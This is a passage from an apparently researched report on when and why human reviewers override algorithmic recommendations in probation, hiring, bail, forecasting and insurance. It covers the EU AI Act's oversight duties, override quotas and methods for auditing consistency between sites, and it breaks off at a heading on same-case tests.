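The two Canadian studies of adults used the same tool, yet the override rate was two and a half times as high in one as in the other, and officers in the two studies mostly moved people in opposite directions. The US federal rate lies between the two, so whether Canadians appear to override more or less than Americans depends on which Canadian study is used. The samples differ in their dates, offences and probably local policies, so differences between officers can't account for the whole gap. The same is true of most comparisons between countries. Override rates also varied between counties within Ohio.

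### Exceptions to a hiring test

Private employers are freer than courts to change how much discretion their managers have. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that gave applicants an online test at many locations. All the jobs were of one kind, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

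The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which made it possible to compare workers hired with and without it. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, the test increased the average time workers stayed by about 15%. This matters because the typical worker in these jobs leaves after 99 days, and several weeks of that time may be paid training.

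Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. After the firms introduced the test, 445 recruiters made about 91,000 hires. Those who made more exceptions tended to hire people who left sooner, even among recruiters whose applicants had similar scores. The firms also recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that recruiters often made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken.

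However, the data don't include job offers, which could make some locations look worse than they are. Suppose a recruiter has ten vacancies and six green applicants, and offers jobs to all six. Two decline, so the recruiter hires four green and six yellow applicants. All six yellow hires count as exceptions, although the recruiter followed the test exactly. A location with low pay might lose both its best applicants and its staff to a rival employer. It would have many exceptions and short job tenures even if its recruiter had excellent judgment. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit this problem.

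Discretion can be valuable, although the probation and hiring results both suggest that a high override rate is a reason for concern. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in one US county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to disregard it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in these families than in the control group, and the overall rate of investigation did not change.

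Grimon and Mills calculate that the teams with the score probably did better than the score alone would have. The score used past child-welfare records, while the social workers also knew what the caller had just reported. The probation officers' stated reasons, by contrast, mostly repeated information already in the score. The value of overrides may therefore depend more on what reviewers know than on how often they override.

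### Judges under one state's law

Kentucky's counties are subject to the same state law, but their practices for releasing people before trial differ vastly, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*. The state has used a risk score in these decisions since 1976. In 2011 it added explicit recommendations to the scores, which allowed the economist Alex Albright to test two explanations of how recommendations affect judges.

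The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* describes how bail decisions changed when Kentucky's judges, who already had defendants' risk scores, also received recommendations. This counts against the usual explanation that a recommendation affects decisions by telling a judge how risky a defendant is, since the judges already had that information. The alternative is that a recommendation protects the judge, who can point out that the system recommended release if a released defendant commits a crime. This explanation predicts more lenient bail for lower-risk defendants.

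If judges use recommendations as protection, those who need more protection should be more willing to follow them. Two judges who are equally sceptical of the software could therefore have different override rates. One in a county where the newspaper reports every rearrest may follow a recommendation to release someone, while the other, working elsewhere, feels free to ignore it.

Individual judges differ as well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in courts, most of it American. In a study of 62 bail judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were much less likely than the others to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak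 predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss a court date.

Judges in Virginia tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than recommended, and the recommendations influenced judges less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that researchers know little about how judges' responses vary between people and settings. According to Grimon and Mills, the first randomised trial of such scores in a court evaluated only one judge, who followed the recommendations 70% of the time.

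### The argument for national culture

These studies hold the country constant, so they can't show that national culture has no effect. An argument that it does could go as follows:

1. People in different countries trust AI to different degrees.
2. People who trust AI more override it less at work.
3. Reviewers in different countries still override at different rates when they have the same job, incentives and training.
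4. So national differences in trust explain part of the difference in override rates.

It seems safe to assume that average trust differs between countries, but even a large difference could have a small effect on overrides. Suppose people in one country are on average half a standard deviation less trusting than people in another, and that each standard deviation less trust raises the log-odds of an override by 0.2. If reviewers in the more trusting country override 20% of recommendations, reviewers in the less trusting one would override about 21.6%. If the gap were a full standard deviation and raised the log-odds by 0.5, they would override about 29%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument needs both a large gap in trust and a strong link between trust and behaviour.

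National surveys also sample the general public rather than the people who review recommendations. A survey might ask a thousand adults about "artificial intelligence", which some take to mean chatbots and others robots. A hospital pharmacist who reviews dose warnings has professional training and years of experience with one program. If pharmacists in two countries have similar training, they may resemble each other more than they resemble the public in their own countries.

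### Whether stated trust predicts what reviewers do

Some of Organon's managers seem to have used the model more than they admitted in a survey, so what people say about a system may not reliably show whether they follow it. These managers may have wanted to appear independent, while managers in other countries might want to appear modern. A survey could then find a national difference in what people say about AI even if they use it in the same way.

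Public opinion is an even less direct guide. Grimon and Mills cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which most of the US public was not optimistic about the benefits of AI in areas such as criminal justice. But the social workers in their trial consulted an algorithm in most cases where they could. They may have been more favourable to AI than the public, or sceptical but short of time. Either way, national opinion would not have predicted their behaviour.

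The Kentucky results raise a further difficulty, because if recommendations mainly protect judges from blame, a judge who distrusts the algorithm has a reason to follow it anyway. Employers can strengthen or weaken that reason by deciding who is responsible when an accepted recommendation turns out badly. A country with low trust in AI and harsh penalties for individual mistakes could therefore have a lower override rate than a country with high trust and lenient employers.

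Comparing countries by AI laboratories' usage data instead of surveys can also mislead, because users choose their own tasks. A laboratory can see how often people in each country hand a whole task to the same model and how often they correct its work, but these rates depend partly on the mix of tasks. Suppose users in two countries both hand over 60% of programming tasks and 20% of writing tasks. If programming makes up three quarters of use in one country and one quarter in the other, and writing makes up the rest, users will hand over 50% of all tasks in the first country and 30% in the second.

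Users also choose whether to use the model. Where few people use AI, those who do are probably enthusiasts, so a sceptical country could have very trusting users. An assigned reviewer can't avoid the system or pick the cases, and usually decides on behalf of someone else, such as a claimant or a patient. Someone who accepts a chatbot's draft of a birthday speech without reading it might check every line of a recommendation to refuse a claim. Usage data could suggest national habits to test, but they can't replace override rates.

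### What remains after accounting for working conditions

Rules alone account for a large share of overrides in some systems. Of the 27,480 overrides in the 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues, 52% followed policies on sex offences, violence, mental illness or young people with long criminal records. The federal system has since changed its policy on sex offences. If a similar change took effect in one country but not another, the two countries' override rates could diverge even if reviewers trusted the software as much as before.

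Workload and administrative duties can also affect overrides. Some probation officers moved people to a higher level because electronic monitoring or collecting fines required more work, not because they thought the person was more dangerous. Researchers who compared two countries and adjusted only for the risk score would attribute such overrides to the officers' judgment or culture.

A country's override rate can also change faster than its culture is likely to. At Zara, acceptance rates in franchise countries almost caught up with those in own-store countries between 2010 and 2013, and dozens of national cultures are unlikely to have converged in that time.

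The Organon data are better evidence for the influence of national culture, because managers' use of the model often still varied by country after adjustment for products and sales. But each country had only one manager, so the variation could reflect personal differences.

### The best reply for culture

A defender of the cultural explanation can object that these adjustments remove the effect of culture itself, because culture may work through institutions. Where people expect juniors to defer to their superiors, an organisation may require a supervisor to approve every override, train reviewers to follow the system and promote those who do. Comparing only reviewers with the same rules, training and incentives would then hide much of culture's influence, just as adjusting a comparison of hospitals for quality of care would hide much of the difference between them.

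The objection is sound, so the third step of the argument requires too much. Culture could matter a great deal even if reviewers behaved the same under identical conditions. But an organisation that wants to change its override rates can still change its rules. If the Porto office overrides more because an override there takes only one click, the insurer can require a written reason, whether or not Portuguese culture explains why the office preferred one click.

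Large differences within countries don't rule out large differences between them. If the standard deviation among offices is 12 points in each of two countries, the national averages could still be 15 points apart. Most of the within-country research also comes from the United States, whose federal districts may vary more than offices in a smaller country. The evidence therefore undermines attempts to infer a national culture from a few offices, but it doesn't establish how large the effect of culture is.

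### A design that would settle it

A convincing test would need many offices in each country. If offices in the same country have a standard deviation of 12 points, a study would need about 23 offices per country for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two countries. Reviewing more cases in each office would not reduce this number much, but giving every office the same cases would reduce it because the offices would then differ less. If the standard deviation fell to 6 points, about six offices per country would be enough.

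Researchers would then have to separate the effect of the reviewers from the effect of their working conditions. The invented insurer could randomly assign reviewers in every French and Portuguese office to rules that require a written reason for each override or to rules that require only a single click. Suppose the French reviewers override 10% of recommendations under the stricter rules and 28% under the looser ones. If the Portuguese figures are 12% and 30%, the rules explain nearly all of the original gap between Lyon and Porto. If they are 27% and 45%, the reviewers themselves differ by 17 percentage points under the same rules, and the looser rules add 18 points in each country.

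The insurer should also have the same claims decided with and without a recommendation, much as Grimon and Mills made the score available for only some families. Comparing those decisions would separate the recommendation's influence from coincidental agreement. The insurer should make some recommendations wrong on purpose, to distinguish a national difference in readiness to override from a difference in skill at finding errors.

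Any remaining gap between France and Portugal could still come from language, schooling or professional training. The insurer could test this in countries with several languages, where offices on either side of a language border may share laws and an employer. It could also study reviewers who grew up in one country and work in another. If they override the system as often as their colleagues do, local conditions probably matter most, but if they keep habits from their home country, that would be evidence for culture. People who move abroad may be unusual, though, so the insurer would need to compare people who moved in each direction.

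To test whether trust in particular explains the gap between countries, researchers would have to measure each reviewer's trust in the system before the experiment starts. If the cultural explanation is right, reviewers within each country who trust the system more will override it less, and the gap between countries will shrink once the analysis controls for trust. If the gap stayed the same, trust in AI would not explain it, though some other national difference might.

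## What can be standardised, and what should stay local

A company can decide how similar its reviewers' working conditions should be, though it can't easily change the culture they grew up in. It can standardise four things, each of which changes a different part of the review: the system and its settings, the rules for when to override, the reviewers' training and feedback, and the override rate. In the table, e is again the share of recommendations that are wrong.

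| What head office makes uniform | What this mainly changes | What can still differ between offices |
|---|---|---|
| System, version, settings and display | The recommendations that reviewers see | e, because the cases differ |
| Rules for when to override | How much suspicion a reviewer needs before acting | Skill at spotting errors |
| Training and feedback | Skill, and readiness to act | Workload and local knowledge |
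| Override rate | The number of overrides | Whether the overrides are correct |

### Why a uniform override rate is a poor target

Suppose the invented insurer orders every office to override exactly 15 of every 100 recommendations. In Ghent, where the model is wrong on 5 claims in 100, reviewers who catch every error must still overturn 10 correct recommendations. In Turin, where it is wrong on 20, reviewers who never make a needless override still leave 5 errors uncorrected. Real reviewers would do worse than these best cases. In general, if the quota is q and the model makes e errors per 100 recommendations, an office must make at least q − e needless overrides when q is above e, and miss at least e − q errors when q is below e.

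A range is only a little better. If the insurer accepted anything from 10% to 20%, Ghent's reviewers would still have to overturn at least 5 correct recommendations in every 100. Error rates also change over time. An update that cut Turin's errors from 20 to 5 in every 100 would turn a quota that was too low into one that was too high, even if the same people were reviewing the same kinds of claim.

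Reviewers can also meet a quota without reviewing any better. Malmö's staff reach 13.5% by overriding at random, and Ghent's could reach 15% by changing a few payments by one euro. If the quota is a monthly cap, reviewers who have used it up by the 20th have to let every later error through. The override rate is more useful for deciding when to ask questions. If Turin's rate fell from 24% to 8% in a month without an update to the system, head office should ask why, but it shouldn't order the office back to 24%.

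### The case for uniformity

The main argument for making offices alike is that two customers with the same insurance policy and the same damage should get the same decision, whichever office handles the claim. But a common rule can still treat people unequally if it fits some places badly, as the translated policy for Quechua posts did. That is a good reason to write a better rule for Quechua and apply it to every Quechua post. Letting moderators each decide for themselves would be less fair, because the outcome would depend on which moderator saw the post.

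Equal treatment also requires consistency within offices. With the variances used earlier for the median odds ratio, the odds of an override typically differ by a factor of 2.6 between two reviewers at the same site and 3.2 between two at different sites, so removing every difference between offices would leave most of the inequality in place.

Uniform records are easier to defend than uniform decisions, because head office can't compare offices that log small changes differently. Reviewers in a hurry may pick the first reason on a standard list, which makes the records tidy but unreliable. Still, a common form restricts only what reviewers write down, so they keep almost all their discretion. Researchers needed such records to examine why US probation officers overrode the risk score.

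Rules can also make it clear who is responsible. Without them, head office can blame the Porto office for a bad decision, and the Porto office can blame the model. There is a real risk that reviewers will use rules to protect themselves from blame, much as Kentucky's judges may have used recommendations. But whoever wrote a bad rule can correct it for every office at once, which is quicker than correcting the unexplained habits of forty reviewers.

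### The case for discretion

Reviewers may know facts that the system lacks, as some of Organon's managers evidently did. But letting managers use local knowledge also lets them act out of habit. Franses and Legerstee (2013), in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?*, tested whether models improve if they include experts' past judgments as extra variables. On average, the experts' knowledge did not seem to reflect anything that the models systematically left out, but including it could help when a model performed poorly.

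The managers may still have known something useful. A manager who hears in March that a hospital will place a large order can improve that month's forecast, but the order won't help a model predict sales the following March. Discretion is probably most valuable when reviewers can name a specific fact that the system lacks, or when the system is performing badly. Head office could allow overrides freely in these cases and ask for more justification in others.

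Local law is another reason for offices to differ. Settled legal rules seem to belong in the software, since content moderators often forgot which local rule applied where. But laws can change between software updates, and some legal terms, such as "reasonable", need interpretation in each case. Reviewers need the authority to depart from a recommendation in such cases.

Finally, variety between offices protects against a shared mistake. Suppose the insurer's model starts to misread a new kind of repair bill, and each of ten offices has a 20% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the offices work independently, but 20% if they all follow one checklist and so notice together or not at all.

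Real offices are less independent than this, because they see the same recommendations on similar screens. An error found in one office helps customers elsewhere only if its staff tell the other offices. Customers are also treated unequally when offices differ in unplanned ways, and those differences may never bring the error to anyone's attention. The insurer could get more of the benefit of variety by creating it deliberately. Some reviewers in each office could decide a small random share of claims before they see the recommendation, and the insurer could then tell every office about any new kind of error they find.

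The arguments for standardising and for local discretion mostly apply to different parts of the review process. Equal treatment and clear responsibility are good reasons to standardise the software version, the records, the authority to override the system and any settled legal rules. Local facts are a reason to let local reviewers judge individual cases.

It is harder to decide whether settings should be standardised or local. In tests, the drug warnings that hospitals chose for themselves did much worse than the factory configuration, which favours a central default, although having every warning switched on would also interrupt doctors more often. But a threshold that suited one Wikipedia was probably wrong for another. Head office could standardise how offices choose a threshold, for instance by requiring the same share of flags to be correct, and let the threshold itself vary.

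### Written criteria and required reasons

Written criteria make overrides more uniform, but not necessarily better. In US federal probation, written policies on whose risk level to raise seem to have made the levels worse at predicting rearrest, and to have done more harm than officers' discretionary overrides.

The comparison may be unfair to the policies, which may have aimed to prevent rare but very serious crimes, while the researchers' measure counts every rearrest equally. Still, an organisation can test a criterion before imposing it. If the insurer is considering a rule to override the AI whenever a repair bill predates the insurance policy, it can apply the rule to last year's claims and count how many of the recommendations it would have overridden were wrong.

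Requiring a reason for each override slows correct and needless overrides equally. If the requirement only makes reviewers more suspicious of a decision before they override it, it reduces both. In an office with a d′ of 2, where the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, moving the reviewers' threshold from −0.5 to 0.5 cuts needless overrides from 278 to 60 but raises missed errors from 7 to 31. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

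Requiring reasons could also make reviewers think harder and so increase d′, but the probation data do not support assuming that it would. Officers gave reasons for their discretionary overrides, and those overrides still made the predictions worse. An organisation could also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances, so that reviewers are not encouraged to accept just because it is quicker.

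### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can make overrides either rarer or more common, depending on which decision needs two people. Suppose both reviewers in Turin override 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, and judge independently:

| Arrangement, per 100 claims | Errors missed | Needless overrides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Both must agree to override | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
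| Both must agree to accept | 0.8 | 15.2 | 16 |

If missed errors do much more harm than needless overrides, the last arrangement may be best even though it produces the most wrong decisions. Two offices that both report "second review" could be using opposite procedures.

Federal probation officers and staff at the child-welfare hotline both needed a supervisor's approval to override a score, but neither case shows what would have happened without that requirement. Supervisors who know the first reviewer's decision are also unlikely to judge as independently as assumed in the table.

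### Feedback to forecasters in 21 countries

Organon tried to change its managers' behaviour without setting a quota. In August and September 2007, managers attended a presentation at head office, where they saw statistics on how they adjusted the software's forecasts and how accurate their own had been, and learned more about how the software worked. *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2011) compares one-month-ahead forecasts by 21 managers, each in a different country, over the 13 months before the feedback took effect and the three months after it. The first period had 8,411 forecasts and the second had 1,941, which works out at 647 products.

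| | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts left unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% | <0.001 |
| Forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% | 0.003 |
| Average size of change, relative to the model's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% | 0.008 |
| Forecasts that managers made less accurate | 50.2% | 48.3% | 0.069 |
| Managers' average error minus the model's, in units sold | +9.7 | −69.9 | 0.066 |
| The same difference, relative to actual sales | +1.8% | +0.2% | 0.289 |

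The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large in the observed direction if nothing had really changed. The managers clearly adjusted forecasts differently after the feedback. The evidence that they became more accurate is weaker than Legerstee and Franses suggest by calling the improvement substantial in their abstract. Measured in units sold, the managers went from slightly less accurate than the model to more accurate, but big sellers dominate that measure. Measured relative to each product's sales, the improvement could easily be chance. Thirteen of the 21 managers improved by the relative measure, and tossing 21 coins would produce 13 or more heads about one time in five.

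The override rate fell only from 99.7% to 98.4%, but the average change to a forecast shrank by about a quarter. Anyone who tracked only the rate would have missed most of the effect. Even the small drop in the rate may be largely due to one manager, who went from almost never leaving a forecast unchanged to doing so 30% of the time. That could account for most of the 31 or so unchanged forecasts.

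The average adjustment shrank mainly because managers made fewer extreme increases. They at least doubled the model's forecast in 2.6% of cases before the feedback and 1.6% after it. The share of forecasts they changed by more than a quarter stayed at about 24%.

After the feedback, the countries became more alike in how much managers changed the model's forecasts. A manager's average change had ranged from 10% to 106% of the forecast, and now ranged from 10% to 42%. But the countries differed more in how often managers raised forecasts. The share raised had ranged from 47% to 67%, and now ranged from 31% to 77%. Some of that widening is probably noise, because there were fewer forecasts in the three months after the feedback than in the thirteen months before it.

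Managers who reduced the size of their changes the most also tended to gain the most accuracy relative to the model. An extra 10 percentage points of reduction went with about 10 more points of improvement, after controlling for two other features of their adjustments. There were only 21 managers, so one or two who had previously made very large changes could account for much of this pattern.

The study had no control group, so other events in late 2007 could explain some of the results. As at Zara, the most extreme managers would probably have become more moderate anyway. Longer-term effects are unknown because another company bought Organon in 2008 and many of the managers left.

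The study also can't show which part of the presentation mattered. According to Legerstee and Franses' summary of earlier research, mostly laboratory experiments, telling forecasters only what happened is usually the least effective feedback, because they can't separate their systematic mistakes from random variation. Information about the data or the statistical forecast usually works best, and results for accuracy scores are mixed. This suggests that telling Porto's reviewers how their claims turned out would help more if the insurer also showed them where the model tends to fail.

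Feedback still seems a better way than a quota to make offices more consistent, because it doesn't force anyone to override a correct recommendation. At Zara, too, franchise managers began to act more like the other managers after a new comparison appeared on their screens.

### When overrides retrain the system

An organisation may treat overrides as corrections and use them to train the next version of its model. The sites that override most then have the most influence on that version. Suppose Lyon and Porto each review 1,000 claims at the rates in the original example. Lyon's reviewers make 100 overrides, all correct, while Porto's make 300, of which 120 are wrong. Porto supplies 75% of the corrections although it handles half of the claims, and 30% of all the corrections used in training are wrong.

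If both offices then receive the new model, it will make recommendations that Porto's reviewers prefer. Porto's override rate will probably fall, which may look like progress, while Lyon's reviewers will have new errors to catch. Training on every final decision doesn't solve the problem. Each office would contribute 1,000 decisions, but those that match the recommendation mostly reinforce what the model already does, so the new information would still come from the overrides.

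The insurer could count each of Porto's overrides as a third of one of Lyon's. The offices would then have equal influence, but 20% of the weighted corrections would still be wrong. Training only on overrides that an independent check has confirmed would be better, but such checks are expensive, and sometimes impossible because an override can prevent anyone from learning the right answer. The insurer could also give the model each claim's office as an input. This would keep Porto's habits out of Lyon's recommendations but build them into Porto's own.

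Sometimes the office that overrides most should have more influence. Turin's reviewers, for instance, override more than Ghent's only because they receive more wrong recommendations.

Singh and colleagues describe how retraining could remove good advice, a problem they call *suppression bias*. In their example, software correctly recommends starting a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 primary-care doctors override it because they doubt their ability to manage the treatment. A model retrained on these overrides as if they were expert disagreement would stop recommending the drug. If other clinics used the same model, doctors there who could have prescribed the drug confidently would lose the recommendation too.

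Their proposed remedy gives more weight to overrides by clinicians with more skill in the relevant area:

P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = σ(β(κ) · [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here r is the recommended action, a′ is the clinician's alternative, and R gives the value of each. The function σ converts the result into a probability, and κ is the clinician's skill, from 0 to 1. Suppose the alternative is better by 1 unit. With β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 2, a clinician with skill 0.9 would prefer it 88% of the time, and one with skill 0.1 would prefer it 60% of the time. The model therefore learns more from the skilled clinician's override.

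Singh and colleagues would also use each kind of override differently. They would use disagreements over judgment to change the model's estimate of which treatment is best. They would drop overrides due to lack of time from the training data, and use those due to a local protocol to train the model on that protocol. If an override came from a clinician's lack of skill, the organisation might offer support.

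This is a sensible way to keep one site's staffing problems out of another site's recommendations. But the software has to infer both the clinician's skill and the reason for the override, so it could mistake a doctor who rightly disagrees for one who lacks skill. The researchers, who work for a company, say that tests of the framework's predictions are under way.

### What the EU AI Act requires

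The EU AI Act leaves most of these choices to the organisation. Its main duties on human oversight cover only high-risk systems. It divides those duties between *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market or into service, and *deployers*, who use it.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under the European Commission's text of the article, a provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

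Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and retain the automatic logs they control, generally for at least six months. Under the article, they can still organise their own resources as they choose when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

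Neither article sets an override rate, requires offices to have similar rates, or makes deployers publish results for each site, whereas the Digital Services Act makes large platforms report the accuracy of automated moderation by language. But the duties on competence and authority apply wherever a deployer uses the system. If Porto's reviewers had no power to reject a recommendation, the insurer would not meet them there, even if its oversight in Lyon was good. A cap on overrides would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that reviewers be able to reject an output "in any particular situation".

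For one kind of system, remote biometric identification (such as face recognition in a crowd), the Act bars deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Because both reviewers must agree to accept a match, this reduces false matches but also rejects more true ones. The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so offices in different countries could have different procedures for the same software.

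None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted one in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification
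- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I

The duties apply to systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The 2026 regulation also softened a more general training duty, which has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. An organisation that wants equally well-trained reviewers in every office will have to set its own standard.

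### Guidelines and draft standards

The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the earlier question of whether a system counts as high-risk. National authorities can also publish their own advice, as Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has done with its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. If several countries do this, their advice could become another reason for offices to differ.

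Technical standards will fill in more of the detail. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings on reviewers' reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and keeping reviewers independent in biometric identification. No heading concerns consistency between reviewers or sites, so any requirement on that would have to appear under another heading.

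According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is also mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A company that buys a system and runs it in twenty offices is not the main audience, although the provider may pass on some of the draft's requirements in its instructions.

An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, is for a wider audience of all types of organisation, according to its scope statement (ISO/IEC, 2025). It offers guidance on human oversight but sets no binding requirements. A company could follow it and still have to decide how similar oversight should be across its offices.

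## How to audit whether reviewers are consistent across sites

The EU AI Act doesn't explain how a company could check whether its offices intervene consistently. US bank supervisors offer more guidance, because lenders have let staff overrule credit scores for decades. A bank sets a cut-off score and normally refuses applicants below it. An employee makes a *low-side override* by approving an applicant below the cut-off and a *high-side override* by refusing one above it. Supervisors expect banks to count and explain these overrides.

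The invented insurer could borrow much of this practice, but ordinary records can't show whether two offices would treat the same claim alike. For that it needs a same-case test, in which reviewers at every site judge identical cases with identical recommendations. A full audit could go in this order:

1. Define the decision and what counts as a mistake.
2. Confirm that the sites run the same version and settings.
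3. Collect the log of recommendations and decisions.
4. Compare the sites' adjusted override rates.
5. Run the same-case test.
6. Investigate the sites that stand out.

### Defining an override and a mistake

Auditors first have to agree on a denominator for the override rate. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a guide for examiners at a US bank regulator, divides overrides by the number of applicants. But software decides many applications without a person. The OCC's *Retail Lending*, a handbook from the regulator of national banks, describes four results: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. Generally, only the recommendations go to staff.

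Suppose two branches have 1,000 applicants each, and staff in both override 20% of the recommendations they review. One branch sends 200 applications to staff and the other sends 500. The manual's formula divides overrides by all applicants, so the branches' override rates come out as 4% and 10%, even though their staff override the same share of what they review. An audit of reviewers should therefore divide overrides by the number of recommendations reviewed.

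The same manual also has a separate override rate for each direction. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refused, and the low-side rate is the share below it whom the bank approved. The insurer should also use two rates, because a single override rate could make a lenient office, which overturns recommendations to investigate, look the same as a strict one, which overturns recommendations to pay.

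The insurer also has to decide what makes a recommendation wrong, ideally before anyone looks at the results. A panel of experts from several offices could judge a sample of claims without seeing the recommendations. Such panels can disagree a good deal, as the experts in Cork did when rating medication advice. If the panel splits on a claim, the auditor can still use that claim to check whether offices treat it alike, but shouldn't score either decision as a mistake.

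### Confirming what each site was running

In 2007 the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US regulator, had its examiners request every cut-off a lender had used during the period under review, the reason for each change, the number of overrides of each type, and any guidance to employees about overriding (*Examination Handbook*, 2007). The insurer's auditor needs the same information from each office, along with the dates of software updates and changes to the screen.

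Documents can be out of date, so the auditor should also run the same few dozen claims through each office's live system and compare the recommendations. Different recommendations mean the systems themselves differ, and the auditor should resolve this before comparing reviewers. If the wording of a system's answers changes from run to run, the auditor should run each claim several times to separate this variation from a difference in settings.

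Data from after a recent update is still useful, but the auditor could analyse the first months separately. The FDIC manual accepts that override rates may rise temporarily after a bank introduces a new system, until staff have reasonable confidence in it.

### What the log should contain

| Field | Why the audit needs it |
|---|---|
| Case number, type, difficulty and language, as recorded on arrival | To compare like with like |
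| System version, threshold and screen layout | To detect differences in what reviewers received |
| Recommendation exactly as shown, with any score or explanation | To establish what the reviewer overrode |
| Whether and when the reviewer opened the recommendation | To separate acceptance from ignoring |
| Final decision and the size of any change | To count overrides the same way everywhere |
| Reason for the decision | To separate disagreement from local rules or lack of time |
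| Time from opening the case to deciding | To find decisions made without reading |
| Reviewer's pseudonym and site | To separate one person's habits from an office's |
| Later appeal, audit or outcome | To find out who was right |

The log has to store the recommendation itself because running the model again later may produce a different one. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a system can also run silently, logging what it would have recommended without showing it to anyone, which makes it possible to compare decisions with and without advice.

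For the reason field, the FDIC manual's three types of override are a good start. An *informational* override uses facts that the score leaves out, a *policy* override follows a special rule, and an *intuitional* override relies on judgment. Reviewers should also be able to add a short note in case no code fits. Offices should keep the original code even if circumstances change. If Porto deletes the code for a missing document once the document arrives but Lyon keeps it, Lyon will appear to make more exceptions.

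Review time is informative mainly when it is short. A reviewer who accepts a ten-page claim after eight seconds probably hasn't read it. A forty-minute review may include a lunch break, so the median is a better summary of review times than the average.

Recording these fields also puts employees under detailed surveillance. A pseudonym gives limited protection in an office with three reviewers, because a manager can work out from the shifts who decided which claim. Under EU data protection law, pseudonymised records are still personal data for an employer that can link them back to people. In France, the Labour Code forbids employers to collect personal information about employees through a system the employees haven't been told about. In Germany, the works council has a say over technical systems that monitor employees' conduct or performance. The insurer can reduce the intrusion by keeping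 the key to the pseudonyms from managers, reporting results by office and deleting the key after the audit.

### Why a funnel plot is better than a ranking

The auditor can use the log to adjust each office's override rate for case mix. A simple method is to predict how many overrides each office would make if it treated its cases as the average office does. If the prediction for an office is 48 and it made 60, it overrode 1.25 times as often as expected. If the overall override rate is 20%, the office's adjusted rate is 1.25 × 20% = 25%.

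A ranking of these rates would put small offices at both ends, because their rates vary most by chance. A *funnel plot* takes account of this. It shows each office as a dot, with the number of cases along the bottom and the adjusted rate up the side. Curved lines mark how far an office's rate could stray from the overall rate by chance, and they narrow as the number of cases grows. For an overall rate of 20%, the limits are:

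| Cases reviewed | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12%–28% | 8%–32% |
| 400 | 16%–24% | 14%–26% |
| 1,600 | 18%–22% | 17%–23% |

A small office that overrides 29% of 100 recommendations would rank above a large one that overrides 24% of 1,600, but only the large office is outside the 99.8% limits. Among 40 offices that don't really differ, about two would fall outside the 95% limits by chance, but there is only about an 8% chance that any would fall outside the 99.8% limits. The 99.8% limits are therefore a better trigger for an investigation.

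The table assumes independent decisions, but one reviewer's decisions usually resemble each other more than they resemble a colleague's. If each reviewer judges m cases and the correlation between the same reviewer's decisions is ρ, the variance of the office's rate grows by this factor, known as the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 16 reviewers in the large office judged 100 cases each, with a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same reviewer. The design effect is 5.95, so the standard error is about 2.4 times as large and the 95% limits widen to roughly 15% to 25%. The large office's 24% falls within those limits. An auditor who didn't account for clustering by reviewer would have investigated an office that may just employ a few people with a strong tendency to override.

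An office within the limits may still differ from the average. With 100 cases, an office whose reviewers would override 28% of recommendations in the long run will usually fall within the limits.

### Designing the same-case test

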